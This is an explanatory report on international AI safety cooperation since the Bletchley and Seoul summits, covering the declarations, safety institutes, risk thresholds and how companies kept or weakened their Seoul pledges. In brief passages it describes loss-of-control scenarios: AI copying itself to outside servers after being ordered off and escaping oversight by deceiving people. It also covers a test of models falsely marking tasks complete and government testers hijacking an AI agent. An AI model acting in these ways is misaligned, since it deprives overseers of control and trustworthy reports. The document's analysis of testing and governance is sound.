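# International cooperation on AI safety since the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits: shared research, red lines and the limits set by rivalry

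## What is international cooperation on AI safety, and who takes part?

International cooperation on AI safety is the joint effort of governments, companies and researchers in different countries to understand and limit the dangers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It includes shared research, common ways of testing models, warnings about accidents, and agreements on what nobody should build. Heads of government took up the subject in November 2023, when the United Kingdom held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted a second summit in Seoul in May 2024. Many of the bodies now working in the field date from those two meetings or the two years after them.

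### Basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as OpenAI's best current model. The boundary moves as models improve, and people draw it differently. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, also includes some narrow systems if their harmful abilities match those of the most advanced models. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), by a Chinese-led group of experts, uses a broader definition. It covers robots and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks of many steps with little human help) and sets no minimum for compute, the computing power used to train or run a model. The definition matters because a rule based on compute would cover different models from a rule based on ability.

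An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes one called Lazy Checklist, in which evaluators give a model unrealistic tasks and check whether it falsely marks them as complete.

Governments run such tests through safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and research their risks. The United Kingdom launched the first around the time of the Bletchley summit and now calls it the AI Security Institute. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. At the Seoul summit, ten countries and the EU announced a network of these bodies, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). All three have dropped the word "safety" from their names.

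A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer or government must act, for example by adding safeguards or halting work. Ministers at Seoul gave the example of a model that could meaningfully help a non-state group make a chemical or biological weapon. Some developers instead set their thresholds by risk, meaning how likely and how bad a harm is, and the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* includes a warning that no universally accepted definitions exist.

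A red line is a behaviour or use of AI that the parties agree must never be allowed, whatever the benefit. One commonly proposed red line is an AI system copying itself to other computers without permission. Red lines are stricter than capability thresholds, because a developer that reaches a threshold can usually continue once it has added protections.

### Misuse, loss of control and military use

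Misuse means using AI to do harm on purpose. The misuses that governments worry about most are biological weapons and cyberattacks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from an industry body, describes the usual biological concern, which is that AI may lower the barriers to making known or even novel biological threats. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools in real cyberattacks.

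Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. For example, a system might keep copies of itself running on outside servers after its developer has ordered it off. This could happen without anyone intending harm. Bengio and colleagues give three conditions for it: the system must be able to undermine control, it must tend to use that ability, and someone must have deployed it where it has the access to do so. Experts disagree sharply about how likely this is. Some think human extinction is a plausible outcome, while others think AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch the problem in time. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at a level that would make loss of control possible. By the end of November the UK institute sounded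 more worried, warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

The World Internet Conference group found many recorded incidents of misuse, especially fraud and cyberattacks. For catastrophic risks, in which it includes loss of control, it had to rely mainly on laboratory evaluations and expert opinion. Misuse is therefore easier for diplomats to discuss, though not necessarily more important.

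Military use is different because the state itself is the user. The subject is mostly absent from the summit texts, and the word "military" does not appear in the Bletchley Declaration. At Seoul, ministers limited their promise of risk management frameworks to "commercially or publicly available" frontier AI, and they discussed chemical and biological weapons in relation to non-state actors (Australian Government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). The World Internet Conference group called military AI an important part of safety governance but left it out of its study. Governments discuss autonomous weapons elsewhere, chiefly under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where decisions need consensus, so a single country can block them.

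### How binding an agreement can be

The weakest instrument is a declaration, a statement of shared views and intentions. Signing the Bletchley Declaration obliged no government to pass a law, test a model or spend money. The parties resolved to cooperate "as appropriate" and accepted that national approaches would differ. A declaration can still lead to further work. The *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, exists because leaders at Bletchley asked for it.

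A voluntary company pledge goes further because it specifies who will do what. The main example is the set of promises in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which 16 companies accepted at first and others joined later. The promises are quite demanding on paper. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a forum post that reproduces the text, includes a promise not to develop or deploy a model if the company cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether a model has reached them, and there is no penalty for breaking the pledge. A government that wants to penalize companies has to write the duty into law, which a few jurisdictions have begun to do.

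A technical standard sets out how to do something, such as how to run and record an evaluation so that two laboratories get comparable results. It is not binding by itself, but gains force when a law, a large customer or an insurer requires it. It then makes a real audit possible, meaning an independent assessment of a model or its developer against a stated standard, with enough access to reach a judgement. Without a standard, auditors can rely only on their own opinion of good practice. Work on these standards is at an early stage. In February 2026 the Network published points of agreement on automated evaluations, and the American institute began an initiative on standards for AI agents.

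The strongest instrument is a treaty with inspection, which binds the states that ratify it under international law and gives inspectors the right to check compliance. Inspection is a form of verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. Two older treaties that ministers cited at Seoul show how much inspection matters. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a permanent inspectorate that visits declared sites. The Biological Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme for years after joining it. Even a well-verified treaty does not bind states that stay outside it, and no treaty with inspection covers frontier AI.

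An incident channel, a standing line through which governments warn each other of serious AI incidents, does not fit this scale. It does not limit what either side may build, but in an emergency it could be more useful than a carefully drafted declaration.

### Who takes part, and what they want

The United States and China are the main developers of AI, and little can be settled without them. The American government wants to manage the worst shared risks without giving up much of its lead. In September 2026 President Donald Trump agreed with President Xi Jinping to set up an incident channel, but was reluctant to add new guardrails for fear of losing ground, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a news report. (American documents now often call AI "super intelligence" or SI, Trump's preferred term, while Chinese documents on the same agreement use "AI".) The talks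 that month did not cover chip export controls, perhaps the most contentious issue between the two countries (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026).

China signed the declaration at Bletchley but is not listed among the governments that backed the Seoul texts. *The AI Seoul Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, records that China was invited only to the ministers' meeting, as at Bletchley. Beijing appears to want a place among those who write the rules, preferably in bodies it helped to found. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization. China also takes part in the scientific work. Bengio and colleagues list China, but not the United States, among the countries that nominated expert advisers.

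The United Kingdom brings countries together and has one of the most experienced AI safety institutes, whose expertise Prime Minister Andy Burnham has offered to other countries. Burnham also wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during the British presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails for the compact: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

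The EU has gone furthest with binding law. Its AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office does some of the work of a safety institute. The EU has an interest in international standards that match its own rules, because companies would otherwise face two sets of rules.

Middle powers such as Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore have technical skill but play a much smaller part in frontier development. They seem to want early knowledge of what the leading models can do and a say in how others test them. Most have set up their own safety institutes. Singapore has also made itself a meeting place for researchers, and the latest result is the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). France fits this group less well. Before it hosted the third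 summit, French officials told CSIS that safety would be one of five topics.

AI companies hold most of the information governments need, as well as the models themselves. Companies including Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI joined ten countries and the EU in *Safety Testing* (2023), a UK government statement from the second day at Bletchley. Chinese companies have signed a separate safety commitment through a domestic industry alliance. A careful developer loses if a careless one can undercut it, and Bengio and colleagues describe the resulting pressure to spend less on safeguards when these are costly or slow. Firms therefore have some reason to support rules, though each would prefer to write them itself.

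States without frontier AI firms are the largest group and have the least influence. Several, including Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and the Philippines, signed at Bletchley. For many, the first problem is too little AI, since probably less than 10% of the population uses it across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, wrote in a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report* that for India and the Global South, safety is closely tied to inclusion and fair access to compute and data. India is an unusual representative of this group because it has a large technology industry and hosted the fourth summit. Capacity is also limited. When the World Internet Conference group assessed 24 countries, richer ones were better prepared overall, but fewer than 30% of the 24 had stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses.

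### A shared interest and a contest

An engineered disease, or an AI system that nobody can switch off, would not stay in the country it came from, so even bitter rivals have reason to want each other's developers to be careful. But safeguards take time, and a government that believes it is in a race will be reluctant to accept delays that its rival might not. Testing also gives rivals reasons both to cooperate and to hold back, because a detailed finding that a model can break into defended networks is both a safety warning and a description of a weapon. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that experts see room for the two countries to work together on common weaknesses such as cybersecurity, amid accusations of AI theft and deep mistrust. The headline of ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation*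 (2026) adds that they "each see the other as the problem."

### Timeline, November 2023 to December 2026

- 1–2 November 2023: At Bletchley Park, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU agree the Bletchley Declaration.
- 2 November 2023: Ten countries, the EU and leading companies back a statement on safety testing, without China.
- 21 May 2024: Ten countries and the EU sign the Seoul Declaration and announce the Network; 16 companies make the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.
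- 22 May 2024: Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agree to work on shared thresholds for severe risks.
- 16 November 2024: Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirm that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.
- 20–21 November 2024: The Network holds its first meeting, in San Francisco.
- January 2025: Bengio's team publishes the first *International AI Safety Report*.
- 10–11 February 2025: France hosts the AI Action Summit in Paris; the United States and the United Kingdom decline to sign its closing statement.
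- 2 August 2025: The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models begin to apply.
- 26 August 2025: The UN General Assembly sets the terms for a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on its governance.
- 3 February 2026: Bengio's team publishes the second *International AI Safety Report*.
- 16–20 February 2026: India hosts the AI Impact Summit.
- 1 July 2026: The UN panel releases its preliminary report; the first global dialogue meets in Geneva the same month.
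- 16 July 2026: Twenty-nine countries sign the agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai.
- 20 September 2026: US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposes an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York.
- 25–26 September 2026: The United States and China announce an AI dialogue and an incident channel.
- 18–19 November 2026: Asia-Pacific leaders hold their summit in Shenzhen, the planned setting for a Trump–Xi meeting to advance the dialogue.
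- 30 November 2026: Burnham calls for a Manchester Compact, and the UK institute publishes its warning about current safety methods.
- December 2026: G20 leaders are due to meet in Miami; the UK institute has undertaken to publish details of new international standards beforehand.

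## What did governments agree at Bletchley Park and Seoul?

The two summits produced six main government texts, three at each. All are short, and none is legally binding. The United States supported all six, while China supported two, both at Bletchley Park.

### The Bletchley Declaration

In the Bletchley Declaration of 1 November 2023, 28 countries and the EU accepted that the most capable frontier AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They named both deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control" as possible causes, and were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also admitted that nobody fully understands what these models can do, which makes the risks hard to predict.

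This is fairly strong for a document that both China and the United States backed. Policymakers had until then mostly discussed AI in terms of ethics, and CSIS credits the summit with a distinct shift towards safety.

The signatories were more cautious about responsibility. They said that everyone, including universities and civil society, had a role, and that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, which includes testing. Governments encouraged companies to be open, as far as the context allowed, about how they planned to measure and limit harmful capabilities, but did not require them to hand over their models to anyone. CSIS overstates the responsibility for testing when it describes it as a call on developers to submit their models for safety testing.

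Governments set themselves an agenda of building a shared scientific understanding of the risks, while each developed policies to suit its own circumstances. They also promised to support an international research network and to meet again in 2024. New Zealand joined the declaration almost a year later. Russia is not a signatory.

On 2 November the countries at Bletchley, joined by Mexico, agreed to support a report on the state of the science, with Yoshua Bengio as chair. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) limits Bengio's team to summarising existing research, without making policy recommendations. That restriction probably helped, since governments that disagree about regulation could still support a summary of the evidence.

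### The testing statement and the first two institutes

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, had faced criticism for inviting China. Sunak (2023) replied in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* that a serious strategy has to begin with "all the world's leading AI powers". But the agreement on testing was for what he called "like-minded governments" and did not include China. Its parties were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU, together with the leading Western AI companies.

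These governments recognised an "increasing role" in making sure that outsiders evaluate the frontier models developed in their own countries, before and after release. They planned to share the results with other countries where a company would deploy the model, if they could do so safely. Since most of the companies present were American, the arrangement depended heavily on the United States. The governments also planned to invest in public testing, explore staff exchanges and work towards common methods and, "in due course", shared standards.

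Sunak called this a landmark agreement to test new models before their release, but the UK government text is more modest. It is a chair's statement, the host's record of what participants acknowledged, and no company promised in it to hold back a model until a government had finished testing. Still, companies had until then been the only judges of their own models, and the UK government presented the statement as a move away from that.

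The British and American governments each announced a testing body during the summit. The British one, the AI Safety Institute, grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a team about four months old. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, its mission was to prevent "surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. It would test models, including open-source ones, before and after release for risks ranging from bias to a complete loss of control. It had priority access to a new supercomputer and, from the first day, partnerships with the United States and Singapore.

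The American institute had a somewhat different job from the British one, which began as a team of testers. The Department of Commerce placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. The department's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) lists the institute's tasks as developing standards for the safety, security and testing of models and for authenticating AI-generated content, and providing places where researchers could evaluate new risks.

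### The three Seoul documents

Leaders met by video on 21 May 2024, and ministers met in person in Seoul the next day.

The same ten countries and the EU that had joined the testing session at Bletchley signed the Seoul Declaration. They named safety, innovation and inclusivity as "inter-related goals", a wider agenda than Bletchley's. The UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) contains few specific promises. The leaders supported efforts to create or expand safety institutes, and they wanted national rules to be interoperable, meaning roughly that a company should not have to start from scratch in each country. They took note of the pledges companies made that day. They also mentioned protecting "democratic values", which would have been awkward for China to endorse.

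The same eleven parties backed a more useful annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024). It lists what their scientists might do together: share information about models and their risks, monitor incidents, build evaluations and data sets jointly, and pool technical resources. The list begins with "may include", so no government had to do any particular item. The annex ends with a "shared ambition" to develop an international network, the origin of the present Network. As the summit opened, US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced plans for such a network and for a meeting in the San Francisco area (U.S. Department of Commerce, *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*).

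The Ministerial Statement of 22 May has many more signatories, 27 countries and the EU. They include Mexico and New Zealand, which had not signed the Bletchley Declaration, but not Brazil, China or Ireland, which had. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that China took part in person and joined the discussion on safety, and MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) confirms that it did not join the agreement.

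China signed none of the three Seoul documents. It was not invited to the leaders' session, so we can infer little from its absence from the declaration and the annex. It could have signed the Ministerial Statement, and it is unclear why it did not. China does not seem to have been refusing all such statements, because it signed the closing statement at the next summit, in Paris, as *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, points out.

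### What the ministers meant by a threshold

The most specific promise at Seoul was about when a model becomes too dangerous to develop or use without safeguards. Ministers planned to identify thresholds at which the risk "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations", according to the text reproduced by the Australian Government. To apply such a threshold, a tester judges how risky the model would be without its safeguards. If the risk would be severe, the model crosses the threshold, and the developer needs safeguards good enough to reduce the risk. The ministers did not say what should happen if no safeguard is good enough.

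The governments named two kinds of model as risks: one that could "meaningfully assist" a non-state group with chemical or biological weapons, and one able or inclined to escape human oversight by deceiving people, getting round its safeguards, or copying and adapting itself without permission. Escape from oversight is harder to test for, because testers have to find out what the model tends to do as well as what it can do.

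Ministers stated only an "ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit of February 2025. The British press release described this as an agreement to develop "shared risk thresholds", but the ministers never wrote that the thresholds would be the same for everyone.

The wording also left open the hardest question, which is how much help counts as meaningful. Help is a matter of degree, and even a good textbook gives a would-be poisoner a little. Two governments could run the same test on the same model, get the same score and still disagree about whether it had crossed the line. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that this is a general problem with thresholds, because a phrase such as "meaningful uplift" identifies the right area of concern but lacks the numbers needed to enforce it consistently. They add that a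 capability test does not measure risk, since the harm also depends on who is attacking and how well the target defends itself.

Risk thresholds can be numerical. California's law on frontier AI, cited in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), defines catastrophic risk by events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. That sets how much harm is too much, but only for California, and somebody still has to estimate whether a given model could contribute to it. In January 2026, the paper found that nobody had published a single authoritative and universally accepted set of thresholds. Companies have written their own, which differ a lot. Magic, an AI developer, would count a model as critical if it cut an expert attacker's cost of finding new software flaws at least tenfold, while Microsoft relies on "meaningful uplift".

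### Promises and results

| Text | Who backed it | Main promises | Binding? | Done by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including China and the United States | Build a shared understanding of risks; develop national policies; support a research network; meet again in 2024 | No | Mostly. The meeting and the scientific work happened. National policies vary widely. |
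| Statement on the scientific report, 2 November 2023 | 29 countries and the EU, including China and the United States | Support an independent report before the next summit | No | Yes. An interim report came out for Seoul, and full reports in January 2025 and February 2026. |
| Testing statement, 2 November 2023 | Ten countries, the EU and leading companies; not China | Test frontier models before and after release; share results; work towards common standards | No | Partly. Government testing takes place, but the 2023 arrangement left access to company consent. Common standards are at an early stage. |
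| Seoul Declaration, 21 May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU; not China | Support safety institutes; make national rules interoperable | No | Partly. There are more institutes, but the rules still differ. |
| Seoul annex on safety science, 21 May 2024 | The same ten countries and the EU | Coordinate research; develop a network of institutes | No | Yes for the Network, which first met in November 2024. |
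| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU; China attended but did not sign | Identify thresholds for severe risk, with proposals before the Paris summit; work on testing guidelines | No | No for the thresholds. Partly for the guidelines: the Network published points of agreement on automated evaluations in February 2026. |

### How much did the summits achieve?

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), written shortly before the Paris summit, credits the first two meetings with the first international declaration on advanced AI safety, the scientific report, the national institutes and a set of company pledges. It argues that the format worked because it dealt with frontier AI, which broader initiatives such as those of the G7 and the UN had not covered, and because regular meetings gave everyone a deadline. It also argues that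 attention from heads of government strengthened the safety teams inside companies. This is partly an insiders' view, because Bengio is a co-author and organisers of earlier summits attended the workshop that led to the paper.

Governments at Bletchley asked for a report on AI safety, and more than 90 experts worked on its first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). By the time of the Seoul summit, Britain's AI Safety Institute had published tests of five unnamed language models. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that none of the five could manage longer, more complex tasks without human oversight, and that simple tricks could get round the safeguards of all of them.

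In later, more thorough tests, the American institute found two new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a system that acts on a user's behalf, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. By combining them with a way of hijacking the agent, the testers could break in on about half of their attempts. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The British institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in the safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, using access the public did not have. These results are probably the best evidence against the charge that the summits were only talk, because government testers found faults in a company's product and the company repaired them.

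It is harder to say how much of this would have happened without the summit. The British taskforce already existed, and the American institute was meant to carry out tasks from an executive order that President Biden had signed the same week. The summit may have affected little more than the timing. Its later influence is easier to see, since by May 2024 Japan, South Korea and Canada had all announced their own institutes.

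China's presence was a limited achievement. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the summits as running on two tracks, a large one that included China and a small one for American allies. China joined the declaration and the scientific report, but the small group took on the practical work on testing. Still, Sunak had a point about the doubters, some of whom had said that China would never agree to anything. China agreed that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, and later negotiators can hold it to that.

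As critics say, nothing in the six texts is binding. The complaint seems a bit harsh for a first meeting of two days, since treaties usually take years, but the lack of binding commitments had practical effects. Before Seoul, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that the UK institute could examine a model only if the company agreed, and that companies' interests shaped the tests. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety relayed a Politico report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given the UK institute their models before release. Such reports are hard to check because companies are secretive about unreleased models, but access was certainly less settled than Sunak's speech had suggested.

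The missing thresholds are a more serious failure, because the ministers had chosen both the task and the date. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* blames the next hosts, who it says ignored the promise entirely. That is probably only part of the explanation. Britain could open an institute with its own money, and Bengio's team could write a report without asking governments to change any policy, but a shared threshold would require each government to accept a limit that might one day stop its own companies. Common standards have run into similar trouble. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which deals with models that anyone can download, found no established standards for advanced AI safety.

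Participation in the summits was narrow. More than 100 civil society groups and trade unions called Bletchley "a missed opportunity" because it left out workers and others whom AI directly affects. At Seoul, leaders promised to "actively include" a wide range of people in later discussions, though Computer Weekly judged that their declaration mostly repeated Bletchley. Most states were also absent. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written by a Chinese-led group, proposes a system centred on the UN, where every country has a seat. Velasco and colleagues would instead keep a core group for advanced AI and add a broader track on how AI can serve the public.

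A small group can move faster, and testing needs skills that few governments had in 2023. But the arrangement disadvantages countries such as Kenya, which signed both the Bletchley Declaration and the Ministerial Statement but was not a party to the testing statement. If a company releases a dangerous model there, Kenya depends on the governments that tested it to share what they found.

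## Have AI companies kept the promises they made at Seoul?

At Seoul, ministers agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks, and 16 companies promised to set thresholds of their own. Twenty companies eventually signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and twelve of them had published the required safety framework by December 2025. But several of the leading companies have weakened the hardest promise, which was to stop if they could not make a model safe enough.

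### What the companies promised

The first 16 signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Zhipu, a Chinese company now called Z.ai, made the pledge even though its government signed none of the Seoul documents. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA joined later.

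Each company promised to assess the risks of its frontier models, including before release, and to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" without safeguards. It also promised to explain how it chose the thresholds, how it planned to stay below them, and what it would do if a model reached one. Each company was to publish all of this, along with its promise to stop as a last resort, in a framework by the Paris summit of February 2025.

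Under the text published by the UK government, a company's approach "may evolve", provided that the company tells the public what has changed and why. But the text makes no exception for what competitors are doing, which turned out to be important.

### Who published a framework

Three signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had a head start because they had already released detailed policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) by METR, an American non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities. About a month after the deadline, METR's list of companies that had published, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, had twelve names on it, although xAI's framework was only a draft. Six companies had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung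 had published a framework for AI that runs on devices, but neither is quite what the pledge asks for.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, was stricter. It checked the original 16 companies against each part of the promise and found that ten had fallen short, including Meta and xAI, although both had published something. It gave Anthropic the best grade, a B-, and gave six companies an F.

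The number of published frameworks was still twelve in December 2025. In June 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still found no framework from Mistral or Z.ai.

### How good are the frameworks?

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a later edition of the comparison, lists the elements in each of the twelve policies. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, but only nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. Only six companies, Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, have all of the last three elements. Those three are the core of the Seoul pledge, so on this reading fewer than a third of the 20 signatories had a framework that covered it. METR does not score the policies, so a weak condition counts the same as a strong one.

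*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers from the non-profit SaferAI, scored the same twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and the median score for safeguards against loss of control was 6%.

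These low scores are measured against a deliberately ambitious benchmark, and nuclear power has had decades to develop its practices. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so most companies could do much better without inventing anything. The study is limited because it measures what companies have written, which may be better or worse than what they do, and gives credit for having a process even if the process is poor. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

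The Future of Life Institute assesses what companies do as well as what they publish. It gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using public sources and a survey that five of them answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, and no company got more than a C+ overall. The experts chose their own weights for the 37 indicators, and the institute could not verify what companies told it. The institute is also a campaigning organisation that has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe.

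| Company | Signed at Seoul or later? | Framework published by June 2026? | Framework score, Stelling and colleagues | Framework grade, Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 33% | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | 20% | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | 21% | C- |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | 16% | D |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Yes | No | Not scored | D- |
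| Mistral | Yes | No | Not scored | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | Not scored | D- |
| DeepSeek | No | No | Not scored | F |

The two assessments rank the companies in a fairly similar order. But Stelling and colleagues graded a version of Anthropic's policy from before the company dropped its promise to pause.

### From a threshold to an action

OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons shows how a framework is supposed to work. The company has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in the subject. "Counterfactual" means that the help goes beyond what the person could have done with the tools available in 2021. The fixed date is sensible because OpenAI could otherwise compare each new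 model with last year's and find only a small increase in risk.

OpenAI's staff test the model, trying to bring out its full abilities, and report the results to an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group. A second report describes the planned safeguards. The committee assesses how much risk would remain and makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide. If the model has reached High, OpenAI's policy is to protect it with suitable security during development and not to release it until the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

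OpenAI rates a model Critical if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process itself when connected to laboratory equipment. The company then requires safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model.

OpenAI does apply these tests. METR quotes the company's finding that early versions of models such as deep research, a research tool, were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices before OpenAI added safeguards. But "meaningful" is as hard to define here as in the ministers' text, so an outsider would struggle to show that OpenAI had judged wrongly. OpenAI's leaders can also accept the remaining risk against the committee's advice, although the board can overrule them.

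### The retreat from pausing

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own.

Anthropic's change probably matters most because its framework had scored highest. In February 2026 the company replaced its binding promises with recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following alone. It now promises only to consider a pause, depending partly on its competitors. Anthropic published long explanations, as the Seoul text requires, but the new policy is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise to stop.

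The third version of Google DeepMind's framework is vaguer than what came before. One threshold had been a model that could substantially speed up AI progress, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024, and the third version removed the figure and the dates. As Stelling and colleagues point out, it also allowed the company to justify a release by comparing the added risk with the risk from competitors' models. OpenAI's current framework also leaves room to adjust its requirements in response to competitors.

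xAI has the worst record. Its draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July the company released Grok 4, whose hacking abilities exceeded those thresholds, without publishing the test results it had promised. The final framework, published in August, dropped the thresholds.

The companies' frameworks now cover more dangers than before, but commit them to doing less when a danger appears. Google DeepMind's new version covers manipulation and models that pursue the wrong goals, and Meta added provisions on loss of control.

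The companies' defence is that a careful developer who stops alone achieves little, because a careless one will soon release something similar. This argument has some merit, but if every company measures itself against the others, they can all use one company's lower standard to excuse their own, which the Seoul pledge was supposed to prevent.

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind said they supported being able to slow or pause AI development, provided that well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify. No company offered to go first. These are reasonable conditions for an effective pause, but they also make the promise very safe for the companies, since only governments could bring them about.

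### The Chinese pledges

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that none of the three Chinese signatories, 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu, has published a framework. It adds that the failing is not specific to Chinese companies, because eight of the 20 signatories have broken the promise.

Other Chinese developers made a separate pledge at home. In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments through the AI Industry Alliance of China, a government-backed industry body. METR cites an analysis by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, of how closely these commitments mirror those made at Seoul. The overlap suggests that companies in China and the United States accept similar ideas about good practice, even though their governments disagree about much else.

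It is much harder to tell whether the Chinese companies have kept their promises. The Future of Life Institute found no published framework from Alibaba, DeepSeek or Z.ai. Chinese companies answer mainly to their own regulators. Rules from 2023 require providers of generative AI to remove unlawful content, correct their models and report to the authorities, but they mostly cover information rather than catastrophic risks. A company can do serious safety work without publishing a framework, and Z.ai does some safety research and has incident-handling procedures. But other governments cannot see most of this work, and one purpose of the Seoul frameworks was to make it visible to them.

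### From pledge to law

Since 2025, lawmakers in the EU, California and New York have turned parts of the pledge into legal duties.

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice, published in July 2025. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework and define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The talk *The EU Code of Practice* lists four dangers that every framework must cover: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The Seoul pledge had let each company choose which dangers to cover.

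Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined, though it is still subject to the Act. Mistral still has no public framework despite signing, perhaps partly because the code requires a company to send its framework to the AI Office rather than publish it.

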